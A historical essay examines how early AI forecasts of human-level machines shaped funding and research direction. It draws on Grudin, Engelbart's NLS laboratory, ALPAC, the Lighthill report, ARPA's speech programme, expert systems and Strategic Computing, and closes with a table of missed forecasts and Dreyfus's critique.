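Grudin had spent years as the interface specialist in AI groups at MIT, Microsoft and elsewhere, and wondered why AI and interface research had so little to do with each other. He writes that history is more about adopting a perspective than about being right or wrong, and he doesn't claim to be a detached observer.

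The boldest forecast Grudin quotes appeared in *Life*, and he does not mention that Minsky denied making it. Without that quotation he still has Simon's 1960 sentence and Good's 1965 paper, but neither man said that interface research was a waste of time. The denial matters less to Grudin's claim that such forecasts were influential, because a forecast can influence readers even if the supposed forecaster never made it. Grudin himself read the article as a student in 1970 and found it reassuring, at a time when political leaders seemed unable to end the Cold War.

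### Negroponte's argument for machines that understand

In *The Architecture Machine* (1970), Nicholas Negroponte of MIT argued that a computer had to be intelligent to be a good partner for a designer. Grudin quotes the argument in his longer history of the field and thinks one of its early steps is wrong.

Negroponte began by warning that any rule is "tenuous, if not subversive, when used out of context". A program that designs houses, for example, might have a rule that the largest windows should face south. This makes sense in Boston, but in Sydney it would leave the living room without sun. Negroponte concluded that a machine "must recognize and understand the context before carrying out an operation".

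Negroponte thought a machine that worked with a designer would need intelligence, because it would have to notice when a change of context changed what people meant. It would need sensors to observe the world for itself. It would have to understand ordinary speech, and also gestures, smiles and frowns, because people express a lot through them. Eventually it would learn the designer's habits of conversation well enough to predict them. Negroponte hoped the two would then come up with ideas that neither could have had alone. The machine, as well as the designer, would decide when it had something to contribute.

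Grudin agrees that the danger is real but rejects the inference, because a person who understands the context can guide the machine, as in the partnership Licklider described. For example, the architect knows the house is in Sydney and can change the rule about windows.

Grudin is right that Negroponte overlooked this possibility. But a person can supply the context only if they can see what the machine is about to do. An architect who receives a finished plan without seeing the rules behind it may not notice a mistake until the house is built. The more work the program does by itself, the harder such mistakes are to find. Grudin's answer therefore requires good interfaces that improve as the programs do.

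Negroponte wanted a far better interface than anyone had, so he is an awkward example of an AI enthusiast who neglected interfaces. But his interface depended on speech recognition, vision and language understanding, which were all unsolved AI problems. Someone who accepted his argument would have spent the available money on those problems, and Grudin notes that funding did flow "copiously" to language research. ARPA started its speech-understanding programme in 1971, the year after his book appeared, though Grudin doesn't show that the book influenced it.

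### What Engelbart was trying to build

Engelbart provides better evidence for Grudin's claim, since he spent most of his career on the alternative to machine intelligence. He had decided at 25 to help people deal with complicated problems, and he went to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1957. An interviewer there advised him not to tell anyone else about his ideas because they would sound too crazy, according to Rheingold's history of computing (1985).

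Engelbart explained augmentation with an imaginary writing machine much like a modern word processor. It would speed up typing, but more importantly, it would make drafts easy to rearrange, so a writer could add new ideas whenever they occurred to him and take on more complicated arguments. An organisation whose members all wrote this way might change how it made plans. Engelbart expected a small improvement in a basic skill to lead to larger changes in the skills that depended on it.

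Around 1960, Engelbart looked for people who might be interested, including Newell and his colleagues at RAND. In the Stanford Oral History Project's *Douglas Engelbart, Interview 2* (1987), he recalled their attitude: if machines were going to be smart enough, "why would you want to worry about building something special"?

This is the reasoning that Grudin attributes to AI researchers, and it comes from someone who was in the conversation. But it is Engelbart's paraphrase, made more than 25 years later, and there is no matching account from Newell. People outside AI were uninterested too. Engelbart had a worse time with a specialist in information retrieval, who kept telling him that his work was just information retrieval with fancy names. Before that, engineers at Berkeley had dismissed his idea of letting people work at a keyboard connected to a computer. Rheingold writes that the response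 was "total silence" when Engelbart published his ideas in 1963.

Engelbart's early difficulties with money had little to do with AI. The Air Force began supporting him in 1959 but paid only about half of what he needed, with nothing for equipment. Licklider's first ARPA grant required Engelbart's group to use a distant computer in Santa Monica, which offered time-sharing for a couple of hours a day and kept crashing. Meanwhile, Engelbart's managers at SRI put another man in charge of the project and told Engelbart he could speak to the staff only when his boss was in the room. The new leader had users type "DELETE WORD" to remove a word. Engelbart thought "D" and "W" were enough, since the screen would show at once whether the computer had interpreted the command correctly.

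Licklider was so disappointed with the results that he cut the next year's funding to a level that would support only Engelbart and one or two others. The project survived because Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA, found another $80,000. Taylor later moved to ARPA, where he became head of IPTO and continued to support the laboratory.

Engelbart called his method bootstrapping. His staff built a tool, used it for their own work and improved it. They wrote their programs and reports on the system they were developing, the oN-Line System (NLS). On 9 December 1968 he demonstrated it at a computer conference in San Francisco. For about 90 minutes he showed the audience how someone might do a day's work at a screen, writing and editing text, following links and running programs. He pointed with a mouse, which his group had invented, and entered commands with his other hand on a set of five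 keys. Charles Irby, who later worked for him, remembered that the demonstration "sent chills down your spine".

### Why the laboratory declined

ARPA stopped funding Engelbart's laboratory in 1974, less than six years after the demonstration, and SRI sold the project to Tymshare in 1977. Bardini and Friedewald (2002), in *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, trace the decline through the laboratory's internal messages. They don't attribute it to expectations about intelligent machines.

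In their account, the trouble began with the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run its information centre, to the dismay of his staff. He hoped that people who came for information would go on to use NLS for their own work, but most wanted only a library. When he added electronic mail, they preferred simpler mail programs already available elsewhere. The staff had to provide a reliable service on a system they were constantly changing for research, and they did neither job as well as they wanted. In January 1972 one of them, Richard Watson, reported that people at other sites regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke" and kept asking why he had gone to work there.

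The laboratory was also losing staff. Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, who had helped create NLS, were among those who left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and 1971. In 1972 Engelbart put everyone who remained into discussion groups that met for at least two hours a week, hoping to improve how they worked together. Staff used the meetings to complain about unclear goals and his leadership. Some then took up Erhard Seminars Training, a self-help course with harsh methods, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald think this made the divisions worse. Part of their evidence is a former member's thinly fictionalized account, so these details are less certain than those from the memos.

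NLS was also hard to learn. Engelbart believed people should put up with a difficult interface if mastering it gave them great power. The demonstration impressed ARPA, which installed NLS in its own offices, but its staff found the system too difficult. Grudin considers this one reason Engelbart lost his funding. The researchers at PARC kept the mouse and concentrated on making their systems easy for beginners.

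The people at ARPA had changed too. Engelbart told the Stanford Oral History Project that how the agency worked had depended heavily on the judgment of the particular people there. Licklider and Taylor had both supported him when others would not, but by 1972 neither was running the office.

AI researchers' disbelief in augmentation may have lost Engelbart some useful allies around 1960. It doesn't explain why ARPA supported him from 1963 to 1974, when hopes for AI were high, and stopped just as those hopes were falling. ARPA ended its speech-understanding programme only a year after it stopped paying for NLS, which suggests that the two fields weren't competing for a fixed amount of its money. If they had been, Engelbart should have benefited from AI's troubles.

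### Cyc and the tenfold gain

A clearer case of direct competition comes from the 1980s. In 1982 a group of American companies formed a research consortium called MCC in response to a large Japanese computing programme. Two years later Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project there. Its staff were to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand until the machine knew enough to keep learning by itself. According to Grudin, who worked at MCC, the project promised to reach this point within ten years. He also says MCC turned down some proposals for interface research because they did not promise to make people ten times as productive.

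Hardly any interface could have met that standard. To do ten times as much work in the same hours, a person must cut the time for each task by 90 per cent. An interface that cut it by a fifth would be a considerable achievement, but would raise output by only 25 per cent. Even a computer that instantly did all of Licklider's preparation would not have made him ten times as productive.

Refusing modest projects to fund a long shot can be reasonable. A tenfold increase is a gain of 900 per cent, or 36 times a gain of 25 per cent. If the two projects cost the same, the long shot has the higher expected gain if its chance of success is better than one in 36. A ten-year wait would raise that threshold somewhat. But the calculation depends on an honest estimate of the chance, and Grudin mentions only the size of the promised gain. A researcher who forecasts a self-educating machine can always promise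 more than one who wants to improve a menu, and nobody can check the forecast for ten years. When Cyc's ten years ended in 1994, it could not take over its own education.

This account comes only from Grudin, who worked in the field that lost out. He doesn't say how many proposals MCC refused or whether they were any good. He also reports that MCC hired many interface researchers, himself included, to work on AI-related projects. One result was an interface that let several people browse and edit a large store of knowledge, which is what a project like Cyc needs. So expectations about AI also created some jobs in interface research, although they influenced what the researchers worked on.

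### Newell's interface research at Xerox

Newell, who had put his name to the ten-year chess forecast, later became a founder of interface research. In 1971 he proposed that PARC study the psychology of people using computers. His reason, as quoted by Grudin, was that programming and debugging seemed to fall "within the scope of this emerging theory" of how people think. The project started in 1974, and Newell worked on it with Stuart Card and Thomas Moran.

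Their best-known early result, published in 1980, was a method for predicting how long a practised user needs for a task. A designer lists every small action the task requires, such as pressing a key, moving a hand to the mouse or stopping to think, and adds up the typical time for each. In Engelbart's disagreement over deleting a word, for example, "DELETE WORD" takes 11 keystrokes, counting the space, and "DW" takes two. At a fifth of a second per keystroke, that is 2.2 seconds against 0.4, so someone who deletes 200 words a day would save six minutes with the short command. The method applies only to people who already know the system and make no mistakes, so it can't predict whether a beginner would remember what "DW" means.

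In 1983 Card, Moran and Newell published a fuller theory in *The Psychology of Human–Computer Interaction*. They described a user's knowledge in terms of goals, basic operators for reaching them, methods that combine the operators, and rules for choosing between methods. The General Problem Solver had worked in much the same way, but Newell was now describing people editing text.

Newell's career shows that an AI optimist could consider interfaces worth years of work, but it doesn't prove that Engelbart misremembered their conversation. About a decade passed between that conversation and Newell's 1971 proposal. The chess deadline came and went in that time, and Newell may have changed his mind about how soon machines would make special tools unnecessary. He may also have cared less about better tools than about a good place to study human thought. He wasn't trying to escape the AI winter,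 because it hadn't started when he made the proposal.

### Did interface research need AI to fail?

Several of Grudin's dates don't fit his pattern well. In his account, Sketchpad benefited from computers that AI researchers no longer needed. But he also writes that Wesley Clark helped build those machines to demonstrate time-sharing and other new ideas, so it isn't clear that AI researchers had any special claim on them. Expectations were not low during the lull, either. Simon wrote his sentence about "any work that a man can do" in 1960, and Minsky made his "within our lifetime" remark a year later.

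The AI boom that followed was a productive time for interface research. It included the NLS demonstration and the founding of PARC, which in 1973 produced the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical display. In Britain, Brian Shackel founded a centre at Loughborough University in 1970 to study how people use technology. Researchers published more than a thousand papers in the 1960s and 1970s on what affects programmers' performance. ARPA funded AI, time-sharing, graphics and Engelbart's group at the same time. Interface research might have grown faster with less competition, but its growth did not depend on AI failing.

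Most of the laboratories that appeared during the AI winter belonged to companies, which had their own reasons for funding them and were not spending money that ARPA had taken away from AI. John Thomas, who worked at IBM's research centre, told Grudin that the company was afraid its market "would be limited by the number of people who could program complex systems". IBM therefore wanted to make computers usable by everyone else. This concern would have made sense whatever IBM expected from AI.

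In the 1990s, according to Grudin, the National Science Foundation redirected much of the budget of its Human Interaction Program to AI topics. It did so even though AI was in its second winter and attendance at the field's main American conference had fallen from over 4,000 in the late 1980s to under 2,000 in 1991. One of its managers told Grudin that his proudest achievement was doubling the funds for language understanding. AI researchers who had lost their military grants were looking for new sponsors, and they could apply for interface research money.

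The two fields also had reasons to avoid each other that did not depend on timelines. AI grew out of mathematics and engineering, while much interface research came from psychology. AI's main customers were governments, which could wait years for results, while companies selling to the public wanted improvements for their next product. According to an *AI Magazine* opinion piece reproduced in *Intelligent User Interfaces* (2017), some interface researchers also considered AI unreliable and worried that it would take decisions away from users. They preferred direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects, for example by dragging a file into a folder.

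The price of computers explains much of the rest. In 2012 dollars, Grudin puts the TX-2, on which Sutherland wrote Sketchpad, at around $10 million. The PDP-1 of 1960, a smaller machine with its own screen and light pen, cost about $1 million and had the capacity of a cheap home computer of 1980. Even a text-only terminal cost $50,000. An interface improvement is worth most when many people can use it, but a better screen layout in 1965 could help only the few people who had screens, and most of them were experts who could manage without it. AI researchers needed expensive machines too, but a government might buy one for a handful of scientists if it expected a breakthrough.

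Computer prices fell during both of the long AI winters, so either the falling prices or the winters could explain the growth of interface research in those years. The 1980s are a better test because AI was booming while computers kept getting cheaper. If AI's success held interface research back, the field should have stalled. Grudin has some evidence that it suffered. AI researchers and journalists regularly announced that people would soon operate computers mainly by speaking to them, which made research on other methods look pointless, and an established journal on human-machine studies shifted its focus to AI. But SIGCHI's first conference attracted more than a thousand people in 1983, during the boom, and two years later Apple's Macintosh became the first commercially successful computer with a graphical interface. Computer scientists, who had shown little interest in the conference,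 then began to join the psychologists there.

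## How the forecasts affected funding and direction within AI

The forecasts probably helped AI attract attention, but ARPA, its main sponsor, funded the work without asking researchers to promise a thinking machine by any date. When sponsors later cut or redirected AI projects, they complained mostly about narrower failures. For instance, machine translation had not become useful, and the Defense Department could not see what its money had bought.

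### Money on a handshake

McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's AI project in the late 1950s with a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. According to the National Research Council, they got these through a verbal agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory at MIT, and in return they supervised some of its mathematics students. IBM had helped to launch the field at Dartmouth but soon lost interest. Around 1960, when Simon made his boldest forecast, an internal IBM report strongly opposed broad support for AI.

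ARPA's money made AI a much larger field. Project MAC, which Licklider backed at MIT, had an annual budget of $2.3 million and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. That third was roughly $770,000 a year, not far from the million Minsky remembered. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh repeats a claim that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined.

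Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, received ARPA money at Stanford from 1965. He described the arrangement in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Feigenbaum and Aspray, 1989). His proposals were "little more than a handshake", short statements of what he thought was important and roughly how he would do it. Nobody at ARPA minded if he switched halfway through the year to a problem he found more interesting. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, peer-reviewed proposals and typically awarded $25,000 to $35,000. When Licklider returned to ARPA for a second term, he told Feigenbaum he was asking for half as much as he should. Feigenbaum's budget rose from about $200,000 to $400,000, and later to $800,000.

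Such proposals left little room for a dated forecast to matter. Haigh nevertheless thinks AI's health depended on persuading rich sponsors that spectacular success was "just around the corner", and optimism may well have helped in conversations with them. It can't have been essential with Licklider, because his own plans did not depend on intelligent machines arriving soon. He seems to have relied more on personal recommendation. Feigenbaum guessed that Licklider had heard of him from Newell and Simon, and admitted that outsiders saw ARPA's contractors as a closed circle of people who had studied with the right teachers.

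### ALPAC and machine translation

Machine translation researchers had made their promises in public. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English, and newspapers wrote about a robot brain. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words, and the researchers had chosen its 49 sentences in advance. American agencies wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, so they started funding research and spent about $20 million over the next decade.

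By 1963 Shannon was calling the results "only mediocre". Muehlhauser quotes his view that a first-rate translation program would need at least a primitive notion of what the text meant, and that this would be a formidable step. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to investigate. Its chairman, John Pierce, had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait for a clever program.

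ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) had 34 pages of text and about 90 of appendices (Hutchins 1996). The committee defined machine translation strictly, as producing a useful translation from a source text without any human translating or editing. By that definition, it concluded, there had been no machine translation of general scientific text "and none is in immediate prospect", as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*. People could correct a machine's output, but the committee admitted that it couldn't say how hard or expensive this would be. According to Pangeanic, a translation company, ALPAC also found human translation cheaper for documents with more than 20 readers. This was presumably because every reader loses time over a clumsy translation, while a good one has to be paid for only once.

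Most of the funding then stopped. Nelson found a small number of institutions still working on translation in 1967, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and Pangeanic mentions a project at Wayne State University. A textbook that Muehlhauser quotes therefore exaggerates when it says the government cancelled all its translation projects.

Machine translation researchers lost funding after the ALPAC report because they hadn't delivered what people expected. But the committee was judging whether machines could produce usable translations at a reasonable price. Its assessment didn't depend on when machines would match human intelligence, so it would not have changed if Simon's or Good's predicted dates were wrong.

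### Lighthill's attack on general AI

In his 1973 report, Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, came closer to attacking what the pioneers had forecast. He approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but opposed funding ambitious attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He was especially critical of robotics. He thought AI's successes had come from modelling in older disciplines, and he expected methods that worked on toy problems to fail on real ones because of the combinatorial explosion.

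In a debate that the BBC broadcast that year, McCarthy argued against Lighthill alongside Donald Michie, who ran the AI laboratory at Edinburgh, and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy later wrote that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion "from the beginning", and the Dartmouth proposal shows that they had. But Lighthill's complaint was that heuristic search had not overcome the problem outside simple cases. To answer that, McCarthy needed a program that succeeded in a hard case.

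According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used Lighthill's report to justify ending support for AI in all but two universities. But the report may not have changed many minds. According to Communications of the ACM, Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, the most important in the country. If so, the council was already unhappy with Michie and wanted a distinguished scientist to provide reasons for the cut.

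American researchers disagreed about whether the Lighthill report affected them. The National Research Council says it led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI programme, which raised some of the same questions, and that ARPA then moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, the home of the robot Shakey. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, said the report "didn't affect this country".

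### The speech-understanding programme

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran IPTO, decided to fund a computer system that could understand continuous speech. Pierce's committee had advised against it. Two years earlier Pierce had written to an acoustics journal to condemn the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who believed in such systems, and Roberts remembered him saying that it was impossible for a computer to understand speech.

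Roberts wanted a system that could recognize 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended one that would handle only 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Newell, who had once forecast a computer chess champion within ten years, was now asking his sponsor to expect less. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year project to follow.

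The contractors demonstrated their systems in 1976. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. Its designers had built in a lot of information about what a speaker might say, so the program only had to decide which of the expected sentences it was hearing. This greatly reduces the number of possibilities. If any of 1,000 words can follow any other, there are 10¹⁵ possible five-word utterances, but if only 20 words are possible at each point (an illustrative number, not Harpy's actual figure), there are 3.2 million. The drawback is that the program can't recognize sentences its designers didn't anticipate, which ordinary conversation would require.

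ARPA did not fund the second five years. Accounts differ on when it lost patience, with dates from 1974 to 1976. Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, so people could argue about whether Harpy had passed. Some ARPA managers thought the whole programme had failed. Licklider believed that it had met its main objectives but lacked "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Some people at ARPA had apparently been hoping for a system that could take spoken orders from a pilot, a much harder task than recognising speech from a 1,000-word vocabulary in a quiet room.

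The researchers had a deadline and a measurable target and arguably met both, but they still lost their funding. Promising something modest protected them less than one might expect, because their sponsor compared the result with what it had hoped to use.

The research proved more useful than it seemed in 1976. James Baker, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, had written a program called Dragon for the same project. It relied on statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow each other, rather than on rules of English grammar. In 1997 his company released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, more than twice what Roberts had wanted. The goal was achievable, contrary to what Pierce had claimed, but it took longer than the five or ten years Roberts had hoped for.

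### What ARPA wanted by 1975

Congress had meanwhile restricted military research funding for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried about how much university science the military was funding. In November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council identifies the law and its exact date.) AI researchers would have had to justify their work even if none of them had made a forecast.

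The researchers were not good at writing military justifications for their work. "What we all knew about the military could be put in a thimble," Feigenbaum recalled. ARPA's staff found their attempts silly and began writing the justifications themselves, without showing them to the researchers. Students later obtained these passages under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted McCarthy with them. He said he had never heard of the work they attributed to him.

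Around 1970 ARPA's director, Stephen Lukasik, began asking what AI had recently done for him. Feigenbaum helped write a long answer. He thought the strongest part was Dendral, his own program for determining the structure of chemical compounds, though he acknowledged that this was a very Stanford-centred view. Lukasik was satisfied. Feigenbaum and Aspray record that at a meeting of contractors in about 1972, he drew a curve showing that most ARPA projects fell to nothing after five years, then a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment. The deadline for Simon and Newell's chess forecast had passed more than four years earlier, but that evidently hadn't deterred him.

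George Heilmeier, who had become director by early 1975, was much harder to convince. That April, Licklider sent McCarthy, Newell and other leading researchers a worried message about him. Licklider wrote that ARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in more than ten years, and that when Heilmeier asked people in the Defense Department what they had got for it, most said they didn't know or that they had got nothing. Licklider's office would mention time-sharing and widely used programming techniques, but the administrators really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were.

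Heilmeier wanted computers to do practical things such as read Morse code through interference, pick out key words in speech, and help with sonar. He did not plan to cut total AI funding at first, but the same money now had to cover applications as well, and he wanted other agencies to pay for more of the basic research. A planning outline from that spring called for a "roadmap" with objectives for applications and science and a way of testing the results. It also gave a reason for spreading the funding that was unrelated to disappointment, which was that it was unhealthy for a field to get perhaps three-quarters of its support from one agency. The outline put ARPA's spending at over $35 million, well below Licklider's figure, so even the programme's defenders may not have known exactly what it had cost.

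In August ARPA told McCarthy that his latest proposal asked for considerably more money than the agency had available. Its managers were unwilling to spend so much on formal reasoning, since understanding mathematical proofs had little to do with defence. They were happier with his vision research, which he had redirected.

Licklider's message doesn't mention any forecast of human-level machines, and Heilmeier could have asked the same questions about a field whose researchers had never promised anything. But some researchers believed that their own exaggerations had caused the trouble. Moravec recalled that people kept promising ARPA more than they could deliver, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal. He had heard that some ARPA staff wanted to teach researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million contracts to almost nothing. Patrick Winston of MIT said in 1982 that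 when money was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". These accounts make it likely that disappointment contributed to the trouble, but they concern promises in grant proposals, which may not have included dates for human-level intelligence.

The damage was also uneven. Feigenbaum remembered the "Heilmeier years" as rough but said any cuts to his own budget were small. (He placed them in 1973–75, which seems slightly too early.) Haigh argues that the 1970s were not a winter for the field as a whole. The main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, when it included one in eleven members of the Association for Computing Machinery. These figures don't show that money was plentiful, but they do suggest that histories of the period give too much weight to the gloom at a few famous laboratories.

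### From general methods to expert knowledge

By the late 1970s, many AI researchers had stopped trying to build a general problem solver like the one Newell and Simon had attempted. Feigenbaum's group instead gave each program a large amount of knowledge about one narrow subject, and people called these programs expert systems.

Funding pressure encouraged this change but didn't start it. Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began Dendral in 1965, before the Mansfield Amendment, and NASA provided some of the first money because it was planning to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. Researchers had also found that general systems were very hard to build. In a 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich wrote that one of the few firm results of AI's first 20 years was that "intelligence requires knowledge".

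Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how Feigenbaum's group built an expert system. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert and turned the answers into rules. In a medical program, a rule might be that if a patient has a certain symptom and a test shows a certain kind of bacterium, a particular infection is likely. The engineer then ran the program on known cases. When the program made a mistake, he could follow the chain of rules behind it and ask the expert what to change.

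In 1972 the group started Mycin, a program for diagnosing blood infections. Its medical rules were separate from the code that reasoned with them, so the group could remove the rules and sell or lend the rest as a "shell" for other subjects. This restored a little of the old generality, but somebody still had to write new rules for every subject.

Companies liked the idea of using software to copy scarce experts' skills, and Digital Equipment Corporation's program for configuring computer orders became the standard success story. But by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, an expense few other firms could afford.

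### Strategic Computing and fear of Japan

In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. The promise of results within a decade clearly helped to win funding, although much of it went to Japan's competitors. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless Americans invested heavily in expert systems. Britain and the European Community also started large programmes.

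DARPA, as the agency was now called, announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and committed $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an automated assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system for managing battles. Industry was to receive about 60 per cent of the money. With Strategic Computing included, federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58 to 69 per cent. Federal spending on AI nearly tripled even without the programme.

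DARPA set precise targets for expert systems, which Gwern quotes in *ARPA and SCI* from Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules and a speed of 12,000 a second, at least 120 times as fast. Engineers could reasonably hope to reach that speed with better hardware, but better hardware would not shorten the interviews with experts needed to write the rules. Mycin's first 475 rules had taken 20 person-years of work, and at that rate 30,000 would take more than 1,200. DARPA expected better tools to streamline the work, but they never did so on the necessary scale, and the general-purpose expert system did not appear even though computers got faster.

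Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of this second boom, in the early 1980s, concerned narrow commercial systems much more than human-level machine intelligence. In a collection of published forecasts, he found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992 that gave dates for something like human-level intelligence. All three extrapolated computer power and seemed unconnected to the excitement about expert systems. He warns that the collection is small and probably biased, so it may have missed others. Journalists still liked to write about the larger ambition. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, then spent most of its length on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

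In 1984, several researchers who remembered the earlier promises and were nervous held a panel discussion at the annual American AI conference. It was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the discussion by describing "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the autonomous vehicles failed to work, the Japanese gave up, every start-up went bankrupt and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

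McDermott had called this a worst case, but much of it happened when he had said it might. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money towards problems such as weather modelling. Manufacturers of specialised AI computers went out of business when ordinary workstations became good enough to replace their machines. DARPA's speech recognition work did go well, and a logistics program it had funded proved so useful in the 1991 Gulf War that a director of the agency said it had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. But by then companies were dropping their expert systems, and Communications of the ACM notes that from 1995 to 2010 the judges of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, chose no work in AI.

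## Why the forecasts failed

Nearly all the forecasts in this table missed their deadlines. The last column rates the evidence that the named person made the forecast.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Due | Outcome | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A program fools an average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time | About 2000 | Missed | Strong: his own paper |
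| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late | Strong: a talk they published under both names |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer finds and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed | Strong: same talk |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Disputed | Strong: same talk |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most psychological theories take the form of programs | 1967 | Missed | Strong: same talk |
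| Good | 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed | Strong: his own lecture |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed | Strong, though people often quote it without its context |
| Licklider | 1960 | Machines alone do much military problem solving | 1980 | Missed | Mixed: his own paper, but a study group's estimate |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence | Within his lifetime (he died in 2016) | Had not happened | Strong, but "may" makes it impossible to refute |
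| Good | 1962 | A machine designs its successor and starts an explosion | 1978 | Missed | Strong: his own chapter |
| McCarthy | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 | Missed | Weak: one sentence by Moravec, 25 years later |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | Missed | Strong: his own paper |
| Minsky | 1967 | Researchers "substantially" solve AI | About 1992 to 1997 | Missed | Strong: his own textbook |
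| Minsky | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed | Very weak: a magazine quotation he denied |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed | Strong: his own paper |
| McCarthy | 1977 | Human-level intelligence | 1982 to 2477 | Open | Fair: a press quotation, close to what he wrote in 1972 |

The table makes the early field look more optimistic than it was. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how fast the field would progress, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one down. Still, several leading researchers gave dates, and every forecast that clearly missed was too early. A good explanation should cover both why they expected the machines so soon and why the machines took so long. A shortage of computing power, for instance, could explain the delay but not why anyone had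 thought the machines were close.

### Extrapolation from small successes

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, attacked the forecasts while some of them could still come true. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he quoted the four predictions of 1957 and hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. He thought the field kept repeating a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

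Dreyfus found that early promise gave way to slow progress in several areas. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. Nine years later, the only improvement Dreyfus could see was that programs used a full-sized board, and they still played poorly. Herbert Gelernter, whose geometry program had impressed Licklider, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines did not meet that deadline. In 1957 another researcher promised that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance. By 1959 the best estimates were five years, and in 1963 a leading expert on translation saw no prospect of a versatile reader.

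The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already explained how this happened in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. A group that solves 90 of 100 problems in a year may expect to finish the other ten in six weeks. If each of those is a hundred times as hard as the earlier ones, the group will need another 11 years.

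Feigenbaum and a co-editor defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Bar-Hillel called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy, and Dreyfus still used the term almost half a century later in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012).

Simon and Newell made this reasoning explicit in a 1958 paper with Shaw, which Dreyfus quotes. They said that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". Minsky's 1967 forecast has a similar basis. Just before making it, he listed machines that played games, handled abstract mathematics and dealt with ordinary-language expressions, and called them "the beginnings".

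The explanation fits Good less well, because he had no program to extrapolate from. It also fits chess less well than Dreyfus thought, because further progress can sometimes come from extending an early success. Chess programs reached the world championship mostly by doing what they had done in the 1950s much faster. Simon and Newell were wrong about how long that would take and how much clever rules would contribute.

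### Did Dreyfus find a limit?

Dreyfus also tried to explain why the later problems were so hard. He studied a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, in which the player first notices that an enemy rook is undefended and then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. But he thought the player had "zeroed in" on the rook through a vague awareness of the whole board, without examining the pieces one by one. He thought no program did anything similar.

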